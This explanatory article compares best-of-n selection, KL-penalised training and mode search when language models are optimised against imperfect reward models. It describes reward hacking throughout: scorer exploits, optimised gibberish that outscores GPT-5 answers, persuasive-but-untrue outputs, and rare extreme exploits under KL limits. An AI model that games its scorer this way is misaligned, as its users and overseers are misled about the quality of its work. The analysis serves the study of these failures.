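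Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum. But picking the best of any number of samples uses only their ranks, so a match this close requires scores that are spread evenly, as ranks are. Best-of-Poisson would not reproduce the 23% share of D.

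### How real training departs from the formula

Nobody can compute the tilted distribution of a language model directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Stiennon and colleagues approximated it by repeating a cycle. The current model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts β·ln(π(x)/p(x)), a penalty for making that summary more likely than it was under the original model. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's parameters so that summaries with a higher penalised score than expected become more likely.

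At the exact optimum, the score minus this penalty is the same for every output, so moving probability from one output to another can't improve the result. In the four-output example with β = 2.7, the difference is 1.49 for each summary. D scores 10 points and has a penalty of 8.5, while A scores zero and gets a bonus of 1.5 because it has become rarer. Real training runs usually don't stop at this optimum, for several reasons.

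One is that training uses only the scores of outputs the model samples. Suppose that a worthless text has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 50, and that the other outputs are those of the example. At β = 2.7, the formula gives the worthless text about 98% of the probability. But if the text never appears during training, its score has no effect, so the trained model is safer than the exact optimum. If it does appear, the next update makes it more likely to appear again, and later updates can raise its probability further. Best-of-n has no such feedback, because each request starts from the same base model.

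Another reason is that the same parameters produce every output. Raising the probability of one summary also changes the probabilities of others, including summaries of posts the model has never seen. Training can therefore generalise a fault as easily as an improvement. The over-trained summaries described earlier, in which one person after another "stubbornly" put something off, look like a trick that spread from post to post. Selection could favour the same phrase, but only if it appeared in one of the base model's n samples.

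The penalty also works unevenly across prompts. Best-of-n moves the output distribution by about the same KL divergence on every prompt, at least where no single answer is very likely. Training with a fixed β moves it much further on prompts where scores vary widely than where they are nearly equal. The average KL can therefore be acceptable even when the distribution has changed extremely on a few prompts. Gui and colleagues add that developers have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of samples. Optimising against that estimate may favour outputs for which it is too low.

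Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It encourages the model to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the model close to the summaries on which the reward model was trained. The second purpose can fail because the penalty discourages large moves away from the base model but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that all texts with some bizarre feature have a combined base probability of e⁻³⁰, or about one in 10¹³. A model that writes such a text every time has moved at least 30 nats. With β = 0.1, moving exactly 30 nats subtracts 3 points from the score, so the move improves the training objective if the feature raises the score by more than that. Best-of-n would need about 10¹³ samples to have a good chance of finding one such text.

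The figure of 30 nats is a warning only when it applies to a whole kind of output. Trained models often write individual texts to which the base model gave a probability below e⁻³⁰, but the base model does too, because almost any long text is that improbable.

### The argument over looking good and being good

In 2022, AI safety researchers argued online about whether training on human feedback is more dangerous than filtering, which means selecting from outputs the model has already produced. The case against training is that human judges make mistakes, and may approve of an impressive but invented explanation more readily than "I don't know". In ordinary text, an impressive explanation is still somewhat more likely to be correct than a poor one. On this view, filtering chooses among texts where that connection still holds, while training changes how the model produces text and so can make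 its reasoning look better without improving it.

The main reply was that the exact optimum of the penalised objective does not have this defect. The tilted distribution and best-of-n both multiply base probabilities by a weight that depends only on the score, so outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds from the base model. If 70% of the base outputs that score 5 are true, the same share is true after either procedure. The procedures differ in how much weight they give to each score, which matters a great deal if the highest scores belong to bad outputs. One participant added that the reply assumes no output has a hugely inflated score, such as one adversarial sentence in a million that scores a thousand times the normal maximum.

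Some participants built a toy model to show how training could nevertheless do worse. In it, a language model has three submodules. One adds both truth and persuasiveness, one adds only truth, and one adds only persuasiveness. Three weights that sum to 1 determine how much each submodule contributes, and the scorer measures only persuasiveness.

Suppose the weights start at one third each and the submodules' contributions are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The contributions average 1 from the true-and-persuasive submodule, 1 from the true-only one and 1.5 from the persuasive-only one. An unselected output then averages 0.67 for truth and 0.83 for persuasiveness. The procedures change these averages as follows.

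| Procedure | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-8, selected for persuasiveness | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Exact tilted distribution at the same persuasiveness | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Training that can change only the three weights | 1.5 | 0 |

Selection raises truth because an unusually persuasive output probably gets some of its persuasiveness from the submodule that also supplies truth. Training puts all the weight on the submodule with the highest average persuasiveness. Here that is the persuasive-only submodule, so the outputs lose all their truth. If the true-and-persuasive submodule had the higher average, it would get all the weight, and truth would end at that submodule's average level.

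The table shows that the harm in this model comes from the limits on what training can change. A model that could represent the tilted distribution would do as well as selection, but no setting of the three weights produces it. The people who built the example acknowledged this limit and noted that it fits badly with the usual view of neural networks as flexible enough to approximate almost any function. They were also unsure how far a real model's abilities compete with one another. Without the rule that the weights sum to 1, training might raise truth and persuasiveness together.

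Their strongest doubt about the toy model came from experiments, in which real systems also overoptimise under best-of-n. The toy model does not explain this, so it probably misses the main cause of the failures researchers observe. It does, however, show why developers do not simply rely on selection. If the persuasive-only submodule averaged 5, a trained model's outputs would average 5 in persuasiveness, while the untrained model would reach that level only about once in ten billion draws.

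In later comments, the disagreement became an empirical one. One participant argued that separate mechanisms inside a model might produce truth and high ratings, so training could strengthen the rating mechanism without strengthening the truth mechanism. Another thought that training would strengthen both, and the rating mechanism only slightly more, so the results would differ little from those of selection. Neither was confident. Gao and colleagues found that training and selection gave similar results at equal scores, which favours the second view, though only for the scorers and amounts of training they tested.

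The argument against training is therefore weaker than it first appears when applied to the penalised objective, but it has more force against a particular training run. The formula preserves the connection between truth and score at each score level. A trained model is guaranteed to do the same only to the extent that it matches the formula, and nobody can check that match directly.

### Degenerate text and lost variety

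Korbak and colleagues list cases in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and computer code where maximising the score made outputs less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty, although poor exploration and gaming of the score can make it worse. A penalty does not rule out such results, as Stiennon and colleagues' formulaic summaries show. The cause there is fairly clear, because the researchers pushed the score harder on purpose.

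Training can also reduce performance when the scorer has few obvious flaws. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on programming tasks with automatic tests. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same task and makes the better ones more likely. One version rewarded a program only if it passed every test, while another gave a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The table gives the share of tasks solved on a held-out part of CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems.

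| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| Trained on fraction of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| Trained on full passes only | 9.2% | 22.7% |

All-or-nothing rewards made the model worse on both measures. Bagirov and colleagues note that such rewards are sparse and hard to learn from, but they did not isolate the cause. The run used a KL weight of 0.01. As their formula is written, the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model, not the base model, so it slows each change without limiting the total change.

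Training on the fraction of tests passed raised success on a single attempt but lowered it over 128 attempts, so best-of-n gained less from the trained model at large n. The same happened on LiveCodeBench, another set of coding problems, where success rose from 21.1% to 26.8% on one attempt and fell from 51.0% to 49.3% over 128. The trained model's outputs also had lower entropy.

Training can raise the average success rate on a single attempt while lowering the chance of solving a hard task over many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy task from 50% to 90% and lowers it on a hard task from 1% to 0.1%. The average success rate across the two tasks on a single attempt rises from about 26% to 45%. Over 128 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the easy task either way, but its chance of solving the hard one drops from 72% to 12%.

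The exact tilted distribution could not produce this drop, because it never lowers the combined probability of the highest-scoring outputs, which here are the programs that pass every test. The lost solutions therefore suggest that the trained model had not reached the formula's optimum, at least on tasks outside its training set. They also show that the KL penalty, as developers use it, does not reliably keep rare good outputs available.

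This loss does not always occur. Bagirov and colleagues also measured the fraction of tests passed by the best of 128 programs. On LiveCodeBench, one pass through the training tasks lowered this fraction from 0.598 to 0.586, but four passes raised it to 0.609, and a variant that reused each batch of samples reached 0.627. On CodeContests, every trained version scored below the original model's 0.710. They cite other work in mathematics and visual reasoning that found the same pattern, in which single attempts improved but results over many attempts got worse.

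Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of narrowing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an earlier language model trained to imitate highly rated samples, also seemed to give unusually uniform answers. Observers first blamed reinforcement learning, but later suggested that the model had trained for too long on the same examples.

Developers who plan to use best-of-n after training can train for it directly. Bagirov and colleagues did this by rewarding each program for its contribution to the best result in a group. On CodeContests, the best of 128 programs then passed 0.718 of the tests on average, compared with 0.701 after comparable ordinary training. A single program passed fewer on average, 0.370 compared with 0.401, but still more than the original model's 0.317.

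## Searching for the one output with the best penalised score

KL-penalised training leaves developers with a model, and they still have to sample from it. Single-output search goes straight to an answer. It compares complete outputs and returns the one that maximises

r(x) + λ · log p(x),

where r(x) is again the score, p(x) the base probability and λ the weight on improbability.

If λ equals β, that output is also the most probable output of the tilted distribution. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, write the logarithm of the tilted distribution as log p(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the search objective divided by β, so the same output maximises both. But sampling from the tilted distribution may produce that output only rarely.

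Suppose a base model can write 1,000 different good summaries of a post, each with a probability of 0.0009 and a score of 5, and one dull summary with a probability of 0.1 and a score of 4. With λ = β = 1, each good summary has a penalised score of 5 + ln 0.0009, or −2.0, while the dull one has 4 + ln 0.1, or 1.7, so the search returns the dull summary. Sampling from the tilted distribution gives a good one 96% of the time, because the probabilities of the good summaries add up. The search leaves out the entropy term of the KL-penalised objective, which rewards variety, so it puts all the probability on one output.

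A search therefore penalises an idea for having many possible wordings. When two phrasings work equally well, each gets half the probability, which lowers its score by 0.69λ points. Twenty such choices lower the score by about 14λ points without affecting quality. The KL penalty in training doesn't have this side effect, because it subtracts nothing for an answer that is exactly as likely as it was before training, however improbable that answer is.

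### The four-output example

The summaries A, B, C and D have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 and scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The table gives their penalised scores for five values of λ.

| λ | A | B | C | D | Output returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 5.39 | D |
| 2 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.32 | 0.79 | D |
| 2.5 | −1.73 | −2.01 | −2.15 | −1.51 | D |
| 2.6 | −1.80 | −2.13 | −2.32 | −1.97 | A |
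| 5 | −3.47 | −5.02 | −6.30 | −13.03 | A |

The search returns D when λ is below about 2.56. Above that, it returns A, the most common summary and the one with the lowest score. It never returns B or C. If D is nonsense with a true quality of zero and the other scores are right, the search gives a true quality of zero at every λ, because A's true quality is also zero. This is lower than the 0.68 that plain sampling averages. If D's score of 10 is right, the search returns D every time when λ is below about 2.56, while best-of-4 returns it 3.9% of the time.

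At β = 2.56, the search jumps from always returning one end of the range to always returning the other. The tilted distribution changes much less. It returns A and D about 27% of the time each, B 24% and C 22%, and a slightly larger or smaller β shifts these shares by a few percentage points.

C loses because the search accepts a less probable output only if the score rises by more than λ points for each nat of log-probability lost. Moving from A to C gains 2 points and loses 0.97 nats, or 2.07 points per nat. Moving from A to D gains 10 points and loses 3.91 nats, or 2.56 points per nat. Any λ low enough for the search to prefer C to A therefore makes it prefer D to both. Moving from A to B gains only 1.96 points per nat.

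This depends on how inflated D's score is. If D scored 3 instead of 10, C would win for every λ between 0.34 and 2.07. Once D scores more than about 8.1, C can never win. A large enough error therefore changes what the search returns at low λ and also prevents a moderate λ from selecting C, the sensible compromise. With thousands of possible outputs, there would usually be some intermediate winners, so the switch would be less abrupt. But an extreme outlier would still prevent many outputs between itself and the most common one from winning at any λ.

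A hard limit on base probability would do better here. If we choose the highest-scoring output among those with a base probability of at least 10%, we get C, which no value of λ selects.

### Why the most probable output is untypical

At high λ the score hardly matters, and the search returns something close to the model's most probable output, called the *mode*. For long outputs, the mode is often not normal at all, unlike A, which is merely dull.

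If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, and only one with 100. Exactly 60 heads comes up in 8% of runs, and between 50 and 70 in about 97%. All heads comes up about once in 1.5 × 10²² runs, so anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin's chance of heads was higher than 60%.

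Most runs of the coin have a log-probability within a few nats of −67, while all heads has −51 and is suspicious because it is too probable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) applies this to text. Human writing falls mostly in what information theory calls the *typical set*, where the probability per token is close to an average determined by the language. If a model's most probable next word has a probability of 45% at every step, ten such words in a row come up about once in 2,900 samples, so text made only of the most probable words is strange after a sentence or so.

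Tan and colleagues report that several earlier studies found human ratings of text rose with its probability up to roughly the level of human writing, then fell. They also prove a result that explains why adding a score doesn't fix this. In a large enough batch of samples from the tilted distribution, the average of log p(x) + r(x)/β is almost always close to a fixed value. Single-output search looks for the output with the highest value of this sum. Unless the distribution is very concentrated, that value is well above the samples' average, as it is for all heads in the coin example.

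### Empty translations

The clearest evidence of this comes from machine translation models that are now old. These systems usually used *beam search*, which builds a sentence one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences. Because it discards the rest, it can miss the most probable complete translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute that translation exactly. Adding a token can only lower a sentence's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

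With a standard translation model, exact search found that the most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, including nearly all those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger model, the share was still 25.8%. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard model scored 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with beam search using ten candidates. Beam search's output was usable because it often failed to find the most probable translation, missing it for 57.7% of the sentences.

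If a model gives each token in a 40-token translation a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 7,500, so an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores higher. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) partly attributes the problem to label smoothing, a training method of the time that deliberately lowers the probability of the correct token by about five percentage points at each step. These reductions compound over a long translation but barely affect an empty one.

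In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that the empty translations were at least partly caused by searching for the mode, though many researchers had taken them as proof that the models were bad. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, then compared random samples with human translations. The samples matched the human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, whereas beam search usually produced translations that were too short. Depending on the language pair, between 7% and 29% of sentences similar to the training data had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, but those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty samples each.

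Faithful samples can still be poor, and single samples scored lower than beam search on average, sometimes by a wide margin. Eikema and Aziz got better results by drawing 30 samples and returning the one most similar to the others, which roughly matched beam search overall. An empty sample does no harm because it resembles none of the others. The method also takes into account how many other outputs have much the same meaning, which single-output search ignores.

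Better models would not remove the problem. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A bad text becomes the most probable output once that fraction exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, sampling returns a bad text once in a trillion tries, but exact search returns one every time. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, a third of the training examples would have to be bad for this to happen.

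Yoshida and colleagues also give an opposite case, in which search does better than sampling. A model has learned from 100-word stories in which one word in ten contains a random spelling mistake. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any particular misspelling. Search therefore removes common errors that take many different forms, but it finds rare ones that always take the same form.

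They also computed exact modes for language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, had an empty mode for 70.7% of them. Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. Some of the other modes were copies of the prompt, and for 46 of Alpaca's prompts the mode was a placeholder meaning that there was no output. Most of the remaining modes were good answers. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with a single answer, which fits the explanation because such answers have few competing wordings.

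### Length normalisation and repetition

Even with a score, the search may still prefer an empty answer to a good long one, because the log-probability of a text keeps falling as it gets longer, while most reward models give one score for the whole text. Suppose an empty answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the log-probability of ordinary text falls by 1.5 nats per token, and a good answer scores 10 points more than an empty one. The search then returns the empty answer instead of a good 100-token one when λ is above 0.07, and instead of a good 400-token one when λ is above 0.017. With λ at 0.05, it would choose the 100-token answer over the empty one, but not the 400-token answer.

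The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne tested it on the 48% of their sentences for which the slower search was practical.

| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, ten candidates | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact search with length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |
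| Exact search at the human translation's length | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the underlying fault in the model, because exact search still scored below beam search. But the gap is only 0.6 points, and exact search did best of all when given the right length, so length seems to have caused nearly all the damage on these sentences. Yoshida and colleagues similarly found that the most probable translation of a given length was almost always fluent if that length allowed a complete sentence. They could test lengths of up to 12 tokens.

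The search can also favour repetitive text, though twelve tokens leave little room for it. In the 2022 dispute about generated faces, one participant remarked that the most probable essay would be a single word or, after normalising for length, the same word over and over. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that each repeat of a phrase makes the next repeat more probable. Suppose a text begins with 20 ordinary tokens at 1.5 nats each, then repeats itself for 480 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Normalising for length stops the empty answer from winning, but the repetitive text wins instead, because it averages 0.07 nats per token, compared with 1.5 for ordinary text of the same length.

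Real loops show the same pattern. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) notes that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity, meaning high probability per token. Yoshida and colleagues add that normalisation also fails to prevent copying. If a translation system very occasionally repeats its input word for word, the copy is about the right length, and for a long enough input it is more probable than any correct translation.

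### Recent models

According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had stopped using beam search by 2026. They normally sample one token at a time, usually after removing the least likely tokens. As a result, most recent evidence about modes comes from approximate methods, such as *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on problems from a school mathematics contest, and all of them looped when sampling was nearly or fully greedy. Smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, while the larger model it had learned from barely looped. This suggests that imperfect learning causes much of the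 looping. If the most likely outputs were bad only because good text comes in so many forms, the larger model should have looped about as often.

Wider searches also still cause problems in some tasks, though a moderate search can work well where there are few good answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measured how often Command R, a language model from Cohere, kept to the right language when the user wrote in one language and wanted an answer in another. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the figure fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of ten, but even here beam search did better than random sampling. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites findings that translation quality drops beyond a certain beam size, but also evidence that beam search is the best method for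 translating with modern language models.

Training on instructions may weaken the coin argument. If the coin landed heads 99.9% of the time, 100 flips would all land heads in 90% of runs, and the mode would be typical. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction training can leave a gap of more than 14 nats between the two most likely tokens, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. A model this certain gives nearly the same short answer every time, so its mode is its typical answer. The same is true of long answers only if the certainty is extreme. At 99% per token, a 500-token answer consists entirely of the most likely tokens only 0.7% of the time.

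### High-scoring nonsense

At low λ, the danger is an output like D, which scores high because of a fault in the scorer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of when a KL penalty fails, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such outputs among strings of tokens that scored highly with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. They compared these strings with normal responses from Llama 2-chat, Meta's chat model.

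The best string scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. If it filled the 133 tokens allowed, that is about −10 nats per token, close to the −10.4 nats for tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. A model that behaved like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and produced this string the other 1% would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million samples to reach the same divergence. The mixed model's average score would be about 0.02 points higher than Llama 2-chat's. Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.0257, but the figures in their calculation give 0.019. Their number would be right if Llama 2-chat's average score were −0.33 instead of 0.33.

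The penalty would have excluded this string easily, because random nonsense is so improbable that even a very weak penalty outweighs a gain of two points. A penalised search would prefer the string to an average-scoring answer of 100 ordinary tokens, with a log-probability of −150, only if λ were below about 0.002.

This is reassuring only about one string and one reward model. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only some of the possible strings and that a stronger search might find higher scores. The result also doesn't apply to fluent text that games the score, and the penalty barely penalises such text.

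A later test did find much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard benchmark of reward models. In two separate experiments, they used reinforcement learning to produce gibberish with high scores, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
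|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Optimised gibberish, one experiment | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, other experiment | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model scored random tokens correctly, so it doesn't reward everything strange. Optimisation finds faults in the model that are too rare for blind sampling to find. Best-of-n is partly protected from these faults because it can make any output at most n times as likely as ordinary sampling does.

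Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their results do not show whether one would have kept the gibberish out. If it were as improbable as the string that wrongly got a high score from Starling, 2,000 tokens of it would have a negative log-probability of about 20,000 nats, against a score gain of 16 to 26 points, and almost any penalty would keep it out. But they describe the text as partly made up of repeated fragments, and language models assign high probability to repeated text once the repetition is established. If the gibberish averaged 0.5 nats per token and GPT-5's answer 1.5, then at equal length the gibberish would have the better penalised score at every λ, because both its score and its probability would be higher.

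## How the scorer's errors decide which method fails first

The optimised gibberish shows that a scorer can be badly wrong about outputs that almost never turn up by chance. Whether such mistakes ruin a procedure depends on how common they are, how large they are, and whether bad outputs get larger ones than good outputs. To compare these cases, write each output's score as its true quality plus an error:

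score = quality + error.

If D in the four-output example is nonsense with a true quality of zero, its error is 10. A, B and C have errors of zero.

### Normal errors

Suppose that quality and error both follow normal distributions across the base model's outputs, and that they are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Gao and colleagues show that outputs with a score of s then have an average quality of

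base quality + (s − base score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where base quality and base score are the averages under plain sampling, and Var is the variance.

If quality and error have the same standard deviation, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. When both standard deviations are 1, best-of-100 raises the average score by 3.5 points and the average quality by 1.8, while best-of-10,000 raises them by 5.4 and 2.7. If the error's standard deviation is 3 and quality's is still 1, each extra point of score brings only a tenth of a point of quality. Best-of-100 then still improves quality, but only by 0.8 points for a 7.9-point gain in score.

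No procedure has much advantage here. Because the formula is linear, average quality depends only on average score, so best-of-n and the tilted distribution do equally well when their average scores match. At the same KL divergence, the tilted distribution does slightly better, as it does whenever scores are normally distributed.

The formula also rules out overoptimisation, because quality never falls as the score rises. But Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall, so they conclude that their scorers must have had some other kind of error.

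Correlation between quality and error isn't enough to explain a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption but keep the normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings

(Var(quality) + Cov) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2 × Cov)

points of quality, where Cov is the covariance of quality and error. If quality varies more than error, this share is always positive. If error varies more, the share can be negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, for example, every extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality. But such a scorer misleads from the start, and a simple check against human judgements would expose it. Overoptimisation requires a scorer that helps at first and harms later, so the line has to bend.

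Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between score and quality among the best-scoring outputs falls towards zero, even while the average quality of those outputs keeps rising. Selecting by score may therefore still be worthwhile when the scorer can't rank the best-scoring outputs against each other.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four categories that Manheim and Garrabrant proposed in 2018. Normally distributed, independent error produces the *regressional* effect, in which part of any gain in score is luck. The other three effects can make quality level off or fall, and answer length provides examples of two of them.

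In the *extremal* kind, a pattern holds for ordinary outputs but breaks down for unusual ones. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the scorer's training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In the *causal* kind, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without improving them. In the *adversarial* kind, a model manipulates its scorer, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do. They expected the extremal kind to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments.

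### One bad sentence in a million

A scorer can be right about every ordinary output and still make one enormous error. One participant in the 2022 exchange about filtering and training imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write any of them, and the ordinary scores are accurate.

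| Procedure | Average score of ordinary outputs | Chance of the bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best-of-100 | 99.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 10,000 | 50.1 | 2.1% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 5,000 | 50.2 | 99.8% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1, scores capped at 100 | 99.0 | 1 in 10,000 |

At β = 10,000, the tilt multiplies the weight of the best ordinary sentence by exp(score/β) = 1.01 and that of the bad sentence by exp(10), or about 22,000. The bad sentence then has 2% of the total weight of a million ordinary sentences. At β = 5,000, its factor is 485 million, and the tilt returns it almost every time. Raising the ordinary sentences' average score to 99 would need a β of about 1, so any β low enough to give the benefit of best-of-100 also returns the bad sentence almost every time.

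The tilted distribution returns the bad sentence half the time when β is about 100,000/ln(1,000,000), or 7,200. Best-of-n returns it half the time when n is about 690,000. A developer can choose a safe n knowing only how rare the worst errors are, but choosing a safe β also requires knowing how large they are. A real training run avoids this failure if the model never happens to write the bad sentence.

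Single-output search does worst. Every sentence has the same base probability, so the penalty makes no difference and the search returns the bad sentence at every λ.

Capping scores, usually called *clipping*, removes most of the difference between selection and training. With a cap of 100, the bad sentence scores no more than the best ordinary one, and the tilted distribution at β = 1 matches best-of-100 on both measures. The scorer's error remains, though, and at β = 0.01 the tilted distribution returns the bad sentence about 1% of the time, as best-of-10,000 does. Clipping helps the search little in this example, because it can at most reduce the bad sentence's lead to a tie for first place.

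In the four-output example, clipping helps the search as well. If scores are clipped at 2, which is C's score, the tilted distribution returns D at most 5% of the time and can return C up to 95% of the time. The search returns C for any λ below 2.07. But clipping also removes D's scoring advantage over C, even if D is brilliant.

Kwa and colleagues raise the same objection with the example of stock trading. Financial returns include rare, very large gains and losses, which a system with capped rewards would have no incentive to take into account. Clipping is less risky where extreme scores are unlikely to be real. Researchers training systems to play Atari games, for instance, have clipped each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

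### Heavy-tailed error

Most scorers probably have errors of many sizes, not one enormous error. Which method fails first then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as it does for power laws and log-normal distributions. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. If a model has a finite number of possible outputs, its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because some output has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues use the term for scores that get very large and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover.

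If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, there is a model with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. One such model raises the chance of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and keeps the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of the threshold unchanged. The rare high scores add at least about c points to the average. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the base model's chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

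The table gives the cost for c = 10. The base model scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the power-law case and e⁻ᵗ in the exponential case.

| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the power-law case, the average score rises from 1.5 to 16.5 at either threshold. The second model behaves exactly like the base model 99.99% of the time, yet its average score makes it look like a great improvement. In the exponential case, raising the average score by about 10 points takes about 10 nats at either threshold.

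If true quality is light-tailed, a model this close to the base model can't have much higher average quality, so almost all of the extra score is error. This holds even if quality and error aren't independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online post on the result, calls independence the weakest assumption of the work before it. The post adds that nothing is guaranteed if true quality is also heavy-tailed.

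With a heavy-tailed score, the KL-penalised objective has no optimum. The sum that normalises the tilted distribution is infinite at every β, so however strong the penalty, some other model always achieves a higher value of the objective.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, and that quality might then increase too. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs exploit the scorer and score a million points each, while its honest outputs score 5. The exploits contribute 10,000 points to the average. Exploiting the scorer a tenth less often would lower the average by 1,000 points, while letting the honest outputs become worthless would lower it by only about 5. If making the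 exploits more extreme requires a sacrifice, training will therefore reduce the quality of the honest outputs rather than the frequency of the exploits.

They also warn against objectives that give diminishing credit for a high average score. Once the average is high, raising it further adds little to the objective, so the best remaining improvement is to reduce the KL divergence by making the exploits rarer and more extreme. A cap on the average score therefore encourages rare, extreme exploits, which a cap on each output's score would prevent.

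Selection fails too, although it ignores the size of scores. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. Average quality returns to that of the base model if quality and error are independent, the error is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than error. Under these conditions, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and such errors are as common among poor outputs as among good ones.

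Best-of-n has the same limit. It is equivalent to picking a random threshold, which tends to rise as n grows, and returning a random output that scores above it.

Before that limit, selection can improve quality a lot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) plots average quality for outputs whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and whose error follows a power law. As the threshold rises, average quality increases, then drops sharply and settles at the unselected average. Among the highest-scoring outputs, score and quality are negatively correlated. This is because a poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot.

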